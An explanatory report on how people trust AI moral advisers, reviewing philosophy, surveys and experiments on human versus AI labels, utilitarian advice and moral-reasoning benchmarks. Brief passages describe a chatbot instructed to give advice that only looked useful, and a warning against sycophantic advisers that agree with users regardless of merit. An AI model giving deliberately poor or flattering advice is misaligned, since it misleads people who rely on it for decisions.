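# Designing AI systems that people trust with ethical decisions

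## What a moral AI adviser is and what trusting one means

A moral AI adviser is an AI system that people consult about the right thing to do. Researchers have built a few systems for this purpose, but most moral AI advisers are ordinary chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people ask about a quarrel with a sister or a promise they want to get out of. Psychologists measure how much people trust and follow this advice, and philosophers debate whether people should do either.

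Suppose someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a stranger on the internet would pay $300. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue each side in four sentences. In favour of the stranger, the model wrote that the extra $100 could pay for a later upgrade or for education, and that the uncle would probably understand "a smart financial move". In favour of the uncle, it wrote that trust and integrity matter more than money and that his gratitude would bring more joy than the $100. Both passages are fluent and confident, but neither mentions whether the uncle needs the laptop or has already turned down another one, which a sensible friend would probably want to know first. Because one model wrote both on request, the quality of the prose is very weak evidence of which option is right.

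### From the ideal observer to the chatbot

The idea of a moral judge better placed than any human predates AI advisers. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that an "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It has no stake in the outcome and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise like a normal person. Firth was analysing moral language and had no machine in mind. Critics objected that no one fits this description.

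Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would come closer to it. Their starting point is that people often fail by their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment drops a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go. Someone who cares about animals buys the eggs with the nicest picture on the box. The proposed adviser would take the user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they meet those criteria. For a user who cannot state any criteria, it would put questions about particular cases and work out rules from the answers. (Other philosophers prefer an adviser that conducts a Socratic dialogue and leaves the verdict to the user.)

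Unlike Firth's observer, this adviser gives conditional advice, such as "if reducing animal suffering is your principle, you ought to go to that restaurant." Giubilini and Savulescu chose this form to protect the user's autonomy, although they do not accept moral relativism. They also expected that users would sometimes find the advice jarring. For example, the adviser may tell a user who asks for strictly utilitarian guidance that she ought to give away half her income, and she may then decide to give a third, or to stop being a utilitarian. They count this as a benefit because it pushes her to make her principles and her judgements about cases consistent, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

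One worry is that such a system would serve a psychopath as faithfully as it serves a good person. Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters" to address this. These are basic limits, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal, which moral experts would help set. The reply is reasonable, but it means someone must decide which principles to rule out, a question the design had left to the user.

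People who build such systems still refer to the proposal, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes an adviser made of several language models, treats it as the founding model. The public got different systems. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) mention two specialised ones: the Allen Institute's Ask Delphi, a prototype that models moral judgements, and a chatbot trained on the writings of the ethicist Peter Singer. The makers of both warn against treating them as authorities. General chatbots also fill the role, though they were not built for it either. A user can tell a chatbot her principles but doesn't have to, and Myers and Everett doubt that developers would, or should, design these products as fully personalised advisers.

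### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI for personal advice depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. In May, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53%, or about 14% of all adults, turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Fewer people seek spiritual guidance from AI. In a poll for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), 6% of adults had done so, and nearly seven in ten AI users said they never would.

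British figures are somewhat higher. In July 2025, Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reported that 18% of adults had used AI for advice on personal problems. An October 2026 poll for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, put the figure at 21% overall and 42% among Generation Z, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The questions were worded differently, so the two polls are weak evidence of a rise. In the later poll, 54% of the users found AI more helpful than family and friends.

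None of these surveys isolates moral questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest, with an analysis of real conversations. From a sample of one million, the company kept one conversation per user, about 639,000 in total. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Anthropic sorted these guidance conversations into nine topics, including ethics. Health, careers, relationships and money together made up 76%, so conversations mainly about ethics were only part of the remaining 24%. But Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a good deal of moral advice must have been counted under money or relationships, as the seller with the laptop probably would have been.

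### Stated trust, influence and trustworthiness

"Trust" covers several things in this field, and much confusion comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another. Stated trust is how trustworthy people say an adviser is, usually on a rating scale. Influence is how much people's judgements or actions move towards the advice. Trustworthiness is how much the adviser deserves trust, regardless of what people think of it.

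Stated trust, influence and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Suppose the laptop seller rates a chatbot six out of seven because it writes well, although she had made up her mind before she asked and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The chatbot has only her stated trust. Suppose instead that she calls the same chatbot unreliable, but its four sentences about market opportunities lead her to write to the stranger. It has influenced her, although she does not trust it and it does not deserve trust. Or the chatbot might give excellent advice that she distrusts and ignores, in which case it is trustworthy but does not influence her.

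Experiments have found such gaps. In one by Landes and colleagues, participants rated a human adviser as more trustworthy overall than an AI, but the advice of each influenced their judgements about equally. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when real incentives were attached to it.

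Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for a property of the system and others for a user's perception of it. This report uses the word only for the property and calls the perception "stated trust".

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust relative to a "contract", a specific thing the user expects the system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can do so and accepts the risk of being wrong. Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would change how much she trusts it.

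Their example is a user who trusts a program because it has a handsome interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since well-funded developers tend to produce both. But she would still trust the program if someone secretly ruined the model, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. In that case, she is lucky not to be let down. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the system's incapacity causes it.

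The definition suggests testing trust by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A second experiment by Landes and colleagues comes close to this, but it used separate groups instead of repeated measurements. Participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own. One group used a version instructed to be very useful, and the other used a version instructed to give advice that only looked useful. When asked about idle teammates on a group project, the bad version recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the good version's advice at 38.0 on average and the bad version's at −33.4. This suggests that ratings depend on an adviser's real quality, at least when the fault is hard to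 miss.

Subtler faults raise a problem peculiar to moral advice. Before anyone can test whether trust matches trustworthiness, they have to specify the contract. The seller may expect the chatbot to give the correct answer, to apply her own principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would, or only to mention what she has overlooked. An adviser could keep one of these contracts and break the others. The first is also hard to specify because moral theories disagree about which answer is correct.

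### Utilitarian and rule-based advice

Experimenters most often use the disagreement between utilitarian and rule-based ethics. Utilitarian advice is to do whatever has the best overall consequences, counting everyone's welfare equally. Rule-based advice, which philosophers call deontological, is based on duties, rights or prohibitions, even when violating them would do more good.

Utilitarian and rule-based advisers give opposite advice in sacrificial dilemmas. In the "crying baby" case, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar when a baby starts to cry. If someone smothers the baby, the soldiers will not find the others. In an experiment by Myers and Everett, the utilitarian adviser endorsed the killing in cases like this one because it would "bring about better consequences overall". The rule-based adviser rejected it because "killing people is just wrong", and added that the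 duty not to kill holds even when killing would have good results.

People's support for a sacrifice depends on whether the victim's death is the means of saving the others, as with the baby, or a side effect. In one side-effect case, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one soldier. When Myers and Everett asked participants for their own view, 70.3% favoured the sacrifice in side-effect cases, but only 42.3% favoured it when the death was the means, and 45.7% opposed it. An experiment that uses only one type of case can therefore make utilitarian advice look more or less acceptable than it is.

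Harming one person to benefit a larger number is called instrumental harm. Utilitarianism also requires impartial beneficence, which means helping whoever gains most, without favouring family, friends or compatriots. Myers and Everett cite evidence that ordinary people's acceptance of one is only weakly correlated with their acceptance of the other. The laptop case doesn't test either of these principles. Advising the seller to take the stranger's $300 because she would be richer is egoistic, whereas a utilitarian would also have to count the welfare of the uncle and the stranger.

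### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, participants, usually recruited online, read a short case and often give their own judgement of it. They then read a recommendation from an adviser, whom the experimenters describe to some as human and to others as an AI. Finally, they rate the adviser, judge the case, or do both. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people in the UK read advice on six everyday dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy", but GPT-4o had written all of it. Because the advice was identical and the labels were assigned at random, any reliable difference in ratings comes from the label. A lower rating for the machine in such a comparison is a case of algorithm aversion, which means trusting a machine less than a person when both perform equally well or say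 the same thing.

Researchers typically measure stated trust with one direct question. Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy the adviser was, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Researchers measure influence either by giving different groups opposite advice and comparing their judgements, or by recording each person's judgement before and after the advice. Landes and colleagues did both, using a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

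Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that trust requires the user to have something to lose, and that asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. A survey participant who reads about another person's uncle loses nothing if the advice is bad. Participants' ratings are still evidence of what they say, so "stated trust" is the right name for them.

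The results come in several units, the simplest of which is the difference in scale points. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the human adviser's reliability at 57.6 out of 100 and the AI's at 51.1, a gap of 6.5 points. Cohen's *d* measures the size of a gap relative to how much individual ratings vary. It divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread. The standard deviation here was about 33, so *d* is about 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

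Partial eta squared (η²p) is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain. Values of about 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 conventionally count as small, medium and large. In the example, the content of the advice affected ratings far more (0.34) than whether the adviser was labelled human or AI (0.03). Participants gave advisers who recommended the altruistic option 73.0 for reliability, and those who recommended the egoistic one 34.7.

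Some papers instead report a standardised beta (β), which measures how many standard deviations the outcome shifts as a predictor changes. Myers and Everett treat a beta of 0.3 as small to medium, and calculated that they would need 1,050 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A statistically significant result, with a *p*-value below .05, means that a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. With a thousand participants, even a very slight difference can be statistically significant, so significance does not show that an effect is large.

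## How people rate the same moral advice from a human and from a machine

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. As Myers and Everett summarise it, people dislike machines making morally relevant decisions in transport, parole and healthcare, apparently because they see machines as having no inner experience. Members of a parole board, unlike a program, know what fear and shame are like. The public apparently thinks a good judge needs such feelings, though this is debatable.

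In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, either a robot or a human advised military cadets on an ethical problem. One cadet wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness", and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets who agreed with the robot tended to give their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, rather than credit its judgement.

An adviser, however, leaves the decision to someone else, and people's attitudes to a machine depend on the job they imagine it doing. In an experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI that either made moral decisions or checked whether people complied with moral standards. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 for the checker and 34.5 for the decision-maker, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Of those who considered the checker, 35%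 mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the decision-maker. A machine's lack of an inner life, which counts against it as a decision-maker, may therefore be an advantage when it checks compliance. Giving advice differs from both jobs, so results about machines that decide can't be assumed to apply to machines that advise.

### Two labels on one text

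Myers and Everett tested how people rate moral advisers in two studies of UK residents, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants. Some participants read that human experts with extensive training can help people with moral dilemmas, and others read the same about artificial advisers built on recent advances in machine learning. Each participant gave a view on a dilemma, read an adviser's recommendation and one-sentence justification, and rated the adviser. They then did the same for a second dilemma, with an adviser who had a different name and followed the opposite principle. Both advisers were human or both were artificial, so no participant compared the two kinds directly.

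The first study paired a case in which a death is the means of saving others with a case in which it is a side effect. Besides the crying baby and the hospital gas, Myers and Everett used two other cases. In one, someone could crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a deadly pile-up. In the other, someone on a damaged submarine could divert oxygen from one unconscious person to a larger group.

In both studies, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame a person more for following its advice. The effects were small, with standardised betas of 0.12 and 0.29 for trust, 0.25 and 0.29 for willingness, and 0.22 and 0.11 for blame. Although this result is usually called "aversion", participants tended to rate the AI above the midpoint of the trust scale. They mostly trusted both kinds of adviser, but trusted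 the human more.

The blame result could matter outside the laboratory. People may think worse of someone who acts on a chatbot's advice than of someone who acts on the same advice from a human expert, which would give chatbot users a reason to hide that they had asked.

### Agreement and principle

The second study kept the dilemmas about the baby and the motorcyclist but replaced the side-effect cases with two about impartial beneficence. In one, Janet, an engineer, has planned a week of volunteering to rebuild houses, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, Simon has saved money for charity and can either give it to a malaria charity that works in distant countries or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian adviser recommended rebuilding the houses and giving to the malaria charity because these would do the most good. The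 rule-based adviser appealed to special duties towards people close to us.

Across all these cases, participants trusted the rule-based advisers more (β = 0.42). But many of them had rejected the utilitarian option before they saw any advice, and an adviser who contradicts most of the people it advises will get low ratings whatever its principle. In the beneficence cases, 66.9% were against the utilitarian option and 21.9% were in favour. Opinion on instrumental harm was almost evenly split, with 47% against and 45% in favour.

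To separate these influences, Myers and Everett scored how closely each recommendation matched the participant's own earlier judgement, from −3 to 3, and added the score to the statistical model. The model estimates whether trust in utilitarian and rule-based advisers would differ among people who agreed with them equally. The table gives the betas for trust. Positive betas mean more trust in the human adviser, in the adviser participants agreed with, and in the rule-based adviser.

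| Cases | Human label | Agreement | Rule-based advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, death as side effect | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| First study, death as means | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Second study, instrumental harm | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Second study, impartial beneficence | 0.29 | 0.49 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Agreement with the advice has the largest effect in every row. A beta of 0.5 to 0.6 means that trust rises by a little over half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of agreement. Strong disagreement and strong agreement are about three standard deviations apart, so agreement can change trust much more than the human or machine label does.

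In a press summary, University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, Everett concluded that trust in moral AI depends on its fit with human values and expectations, as well as on accuracy and consistency. The data support this for the trust participants reported. But participants had given their own verdict before they read the advice, so the easiest way for an adviser to score well would be to repeat that verdict. Myers and Everett do not want developers to build "AI-powered sycophants", systems that agree with their users regardless of the merits. They also note that an adviser released to the public will rarely know a user's view of a dilemma in advance.

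The last column shows what remains for the principle itself to explain. In the cases about harm, rule-based advisers kept a small advantage. This was true even of the side-effect cases, where the raw ratings had favoured the utilitarian adviser because most participants shared its view. In the beneficence cases the advantage disappeared. (The results table prints a large test statistic for this comparison, which must be a slip, since the beta and the *p*-value of .861 beside it match the text.)

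People seem to trust an adviser who would send Janet to the building site less mainly because they think she should be with her mother. Disagreement doesn't fully explain their lower trust in an adviser who would smother the baby, which remains after allowing for whether they would smother the baby themselves. In the harm cases, whether participants agreed with the adviser also affected their trust less for rule-based advisers than for utilitarian ones. This may be because participants who favour the killing can still respect an adviser who refuses to recommend it, while those who oppose it have little respect for an adviser who endorses it.

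Both human and AI advisers lost trust when they endorsed instrumental harm. The trade publication Medical Economics reported that AI advisers "faced even greater skepticism when they applied utilitarian principles", which is true of the overall ratings. But in the second study, after controlling for agreement with the advice, the penalty was larger for humans than for AI (β = 0.23, *p* = .019). The trust gap between human and AI advisers was therefore smaller when they recommended the killing than when they opposed it.

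This result is tentative, because the first study found no significant difference of this kind and the second found one only after controlling for agreement. Still, the two studies give no reason to think that people judge machines more harshly than humans for giving utilitarian advice.

### The suspicion of a fluke

Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected a human or AI adviser to share their view on a new moral problem. The more participants agreed with a human's advice, such as a recommendation to leave the poisonous gas where it is, the more they expected to agree with that person again. Agreeing with the same advice from an AI did not raise this expectation in the same way. The effect was small in both studies (β = 0.10 and 0.19) but statistically significant in each.

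Suspicion of a machine's moral advice fits Bigman and Gray's account. If a machine does not understand why killing is wrong, its correct verdict about one killing may be luck. The suspicion is also not obviously a mistake, because people have met many humans and can infer a good deal about someone's character from a single refusal to kill. They know much less about how an unfamiliar program reaches its verdicts, so one correct verdict is weaker evidence that the next will be correct.

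Trust was highest when participants agreed with the advice and also expected to agree in the future, so matching a user's verdict on one question may earn an AI less trust than it would earn a person. But Myers and Everett did not vary these expectations experimentally, so expecting to disagree may lower trust or may just be another way of expressing distrust.

### Why endorsing a sacrifice costs trust

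The finding that people trust utilitarians less first came from research on how people judge other people. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man off a bridge would save five others. Participants judged two people who had answered it. One had said that it is better to save five lives than one, and the other had said that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the second person as more trustworthy and trusted that person more in a trust game, in which one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return a share. Myers and Everett report that several independent groups have since found the same pattern.

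The usual explanation is that people judge others partly as possible friends and partners. Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save several others might one day sacrifice a friend for the same reason. Refusing to push suggests a commitment to other people that does not depend on how many lives could be saved. In line with this, participants in the 2016 research distrusted a utilitarian less when he said he had found the decision very difficult.

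People may instead distrust utilitarians because their verdicts change with the consequences, which makes them harder to predict. The evidence conflicts. In the 2016 research, people preferred someone who respected others' wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral norm, to someone who followed rules regardless of the harm. This suggests that people do not value predictability for its own sake. But Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that making utilitarians seem more predictable eliminated the distrust.

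An adviser's social role affects how people respond to impartial beneficence. Everett and colleagues found in 2018 that people who favoured the greater good over special obligations seemed worse friends but better political leaders. In 2021 they reported an experiment on the Covid-19 pandemic with about 23,000 participants in 22 countries. Leaders lost trust if they endorsed instrumental harm and gained it if they endorsed impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. Myers and Everett considered whether an AI adviser might benefit in the same way because it is a disinterested party, but found that it did not.

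The partnership explanation, however, predicts a smaller penalty for machines that endorse harm, because people don't rely on an AI adviser's loyalty as they do on a friend's. Myers and Everett suggest a different reason, that people already expect machines to be utilitarian. They cite Malle and colleagues (2015), who found that people blamed an AI less than a human for a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma. The two explanations may both be true. Either way, a machine might be useful for raising an option that deserves consideration but that a human adviser would be embarrassed to mention.

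### Is AI as utilitarian as people expect?

To test the expectation, Myers and Everett asked participants in the second study how surprising they found the advice. Utilitarian advice was less surprising from an AI, and rule-based advice was less surprising from a human (β = −0.65 for the interaction, the largest effect of the human or AI label in either study). In a later experiment, 48.5% of participants picked the adviser that always endorsed the sacrifice as the one most likely to be an AI. Greater surprise was also associated with lower trust (β = −0.33). An AI that refuses to recommend a killing therefore gains trust for its principle but may lose some because its advice is unexpected.

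Actual chatbots fit this picture poorly. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 scenarios that researchers had previously given to human participants. These included the footbridge, lying on a CV to get a job, and a hospital director's choice of whether to take his son off a ventilator to save five Covid-19 patients. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and rule-based answers to others, depending on the details. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, in which language models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. In a footbridge case, that preference favors the non-utilitarian answer.

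This result rests on a narrow basis of 12 scenarios and two models, both now old. It is most informative about the chatbots available around the time of Myers and Everett's research. A later model could lean further in either direction, since its developer's training affects how it answers. The result suggests that Myers and Everett's participants were relying on a stereotype, but the participants may not have been thinking of chatbots at all. Myers and Everett deliberately avoided the look of ChatGPT, and a reader told only that an artificial adviser uses machine learning may well imagine something closer to a calculator.

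People may rely on a stereotype of how AI reasons when they read moral advice. In *A moral Turing test*, a series of experiments published by Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" affected both their guesses and how much they agreed with the justifications. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, and the paper suggests this may be because they expected an AI to favour it.

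### Other countries and other human advisers

Myers and Everett recruited all their participants in the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary in the *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, describes a far larger study, with 6,896 participants in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, "particularly when the advice reflects utilitarian principles". They still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based.

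Read literally, the summary implies that utilitarian advice widened the gap in trust between human and machine advisers, but in Myers and Everett's second study it narrowed the gap once the analysis controlled for agreement. The summary may conflate two separate effects, lower trust in machines and lower trust in utilitarians, as the coverage of the British research did. The general preference for human advisers seems to extend beyond the UK, although an average over 12 countries can hide large differences between them.

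Which human the machine is compared with also matters. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) compared trust in AI with trust in various groups of people in China and the United States. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant ones. The study measured trust in general, so the pattern may differ for moral advice, but it suggests that trust in "humans" is not a single quantity. Someone who would much rather ask her sister than a chatbot may still prefer the chatbot to a stranger. The human advisers in Myers and Everett's studies were also strangers, though they had the advantage of being experts.

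Some experiments find no overall gap. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated robot and human advisers about equally for moral trustworthiness. The Bayes factor was 0.16, meaning the results were about six times more likely if the type of adviser made no difference than if it did. When advisers recommended taking action, participants rated robots as more capable than humans (5.15 versus 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7). When advisers recommended doing nothing, humans scored slightly higher, but the evidence for that difference was inconclusive. If action was the utilitarian option, as it usually is in such dilemmas, the robots benefited from giving the advice that people expect from a machine.

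### When readers do not know who wrote the advice

Other studies seem to find the opposite. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) put the same moral questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to college-educated adults. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as why it is wrong to punch a delivery boy in the nose, to subtler ones, such as whether a man may wear a ripped T-shirt and shorts to his mother's funeral. A sample of 286 US adults then compared ten pairs of answers. According to Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, they rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational.

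Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a later model, GPT-4o. Raters found its ethical advice more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. They also rated it above advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York University philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out one weakness of the comparison with Appiah, which is that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of his columns, along with his answers.

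Raters in both studies did not know who had written each answer. Aharoni and colleagues waited until participants had rated the answers to reveal that a computer had written one in each pair. Aharoni and Dillion compared different texts without labels, whereas Myers and Everett changed the label on the same text. The results are compatible because readers can rate a machine's answer higher and still trust it less when they learn that a machine wrote it.

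The choice of human writers also helps to explain how much higher people rated the machine's advice. According to Meincke and colleagues, the human writers in Aharoni's study were philosophy undergraduates, who are not a very demanding standard for moral advice, and a much less demanding one than Appiah.

Removing the label doesn't completely hide the source. When Aharoni's participants tried to identify the AI's answers, they were right about 80% of the time, and most mentioned word choice and length as clues. Some may have suspected which answers were the AI's while rating them, and if so, they preferred those answers anyway.

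Meincke and colleagues measured the quality of the text and the effect of the label together. They used 20 dilemmas that "The Ethicist" had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned the answers. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style. In a pilot study, readers who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57% of choices. A small panel of academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, though with so few experts this preference could easily be due to chance.

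In the main experiment, readers who did not know the source judged the AI's advice more useful than Appiah's in 53.7% of cases. Among readers who knew the source, the figure was 46.8%. Those readers also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher for usefulness on a seven-point scale, while there was no reliable difference in ratings among readers who did not know the source.

A third group saw only the dilemmas, without any advice, and chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. Meincke and colleagues asked this group which adviser they would prefer, but asked the other groups which advice was more useful. The low figure may therefore be partly due to the different question, as well as to the lack of advice.

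*A moral Turing test* compares the effect of a justification's real source with the effect of the source participants believed it had. Participants did not prefer human-written justifications overall, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the machine's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. The paper treats this as a bias against AI, but participants formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the argument. Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem, and they also find a modest penalty for the AI label.

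### Religious users

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans who prayed and attended services more often also asked AI chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two survey samples of 348 and 347 people, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. Some religious authorities, however, are wary of moral advice from machines, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

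The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. Their scores for consulting 13 other sources, none of them religious or artificial, accounted for most of the link. The second strongest explanation was a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions, which is closer to stated trust. But in the second sample, religious practice no longer significantly predicted that belief after controlling for age, politics and other background factors. A tendency to see chatbots as humanlike and a general deference to authority explained little once the analysis included all the explanations.

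Both surveys are correlational, so they cannot establish that religious practice makes people consult AI. How often people consult a chatbot is also an uncertain measure of how much they trust it. A believer who also asks parents, friends and colleagues may give the chatbot's advice less weight than someone who consults only the chatbot.

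## Accuracy and consistency in moral advice, and how far they raise trust

Everett concludes that trust in moral AI depends on human values as well as on accuracy and consistency. This assumes that moral advice can be more or less accurate, but nobody has an authoritative answer to the laptop seller's case to check advice against. Researchers can only measure moral accuracy as the share of an adviser's verdicts that match a chosen standard, and an adviser that does well by one standard may do badly by another. Consistency is easier to measure, because researchers only need to compare an adviser's answers to two versions of a case that deserve the same answer.

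### Choosing a benchmark

The easiest benchmark to use is majority opinion. In the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, people in many countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an emergency. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares human preferences with the choices of GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on nine points, such as whether the car should favour humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, or people who are obeying the law. The comparison shows how closely a model's choices match the public's. But the original experiment found systematic differences between cultures, so by this benchmark the same model can be accurate in one country and inaccurate in another.

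Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting people's answers is not moral competence, and give the Allen Institute's Delphi as an example of a system that makes such predictions. They draw an analogy with mathematics, where a program that predicts most people's answer to a sum gets the sum wrong whenever most people do.

If the correct verdict is defined as whatever most people think, accuracy and agreement with the public are also the same by definition. No experiment can then show which of them trust depends on, which is the question Everett's conclusion raises. Separating them requires a benchmark that is independent of public opinion.

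A panel of experts would be independent, but moral philosophers disagree, often about the very cases people want advice on. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue against treating any set of verdicts as the ground truth. They would rather judge whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent.

*MoReBench* (2025) grades moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Its 1,000 scenarios include everyday ones, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend kindly cooked. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 ("critically detrimental") to +3 ("critically important"). A language model decides which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. The reasoning scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none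 with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse.

The benchmark's developers tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on the reasoning they produce before they answer. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those for identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those for weighing them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor may stop thinking for themselves and play worse in the next tournament.

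To check that the rubrics did not favour one conclusion, the developers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a reliable difference. This neutrality is a strength of the rubrics, but it also means that they do not measure moral accuracy. A good argument for keeping the promise to the uncle can score as highly as a good argument for taking the stranger's $300.

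In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute the low scores to how *MoReBench* tests models. The philosophers had to list everything relevant to a case, while the models only had to discuss it. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write the rubrics themselves, the models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, compared with about 70% in their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

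The correction to the rubrics is convincing, but the coverage result is less impressive than it looks. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%, and the somewhat larger Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that barely separates these models probably measures whether a model can produce a long list of considerations, which is the easier part of moral reasoning. The seller with the laptop receives an answer, and Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into an answer is a different task from listing them.

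Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made a broader proposal in *Nature* in 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained it to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Models are trained on most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous case may be memorized. The researchers therefore want testers to use new cases, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother, and to repeat each case with different wordings, formats, and details. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it is part of planning a surprise party. A competent model would change its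 answer if told about the party, but not if told that the deception happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

Under this proposal, a good adviser must give the same verdict when only unimportant details change, and be ready to change it when something important does. This still requires a benchmark, because someone has to decide which details are important. Everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant, but a utilitarian thinks it makes no difference in itself whether a victim's death is the means of saving others or a side effect, while many other people think it matters a great deal. The researchers also accept that moral standards vary between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need their own tests.

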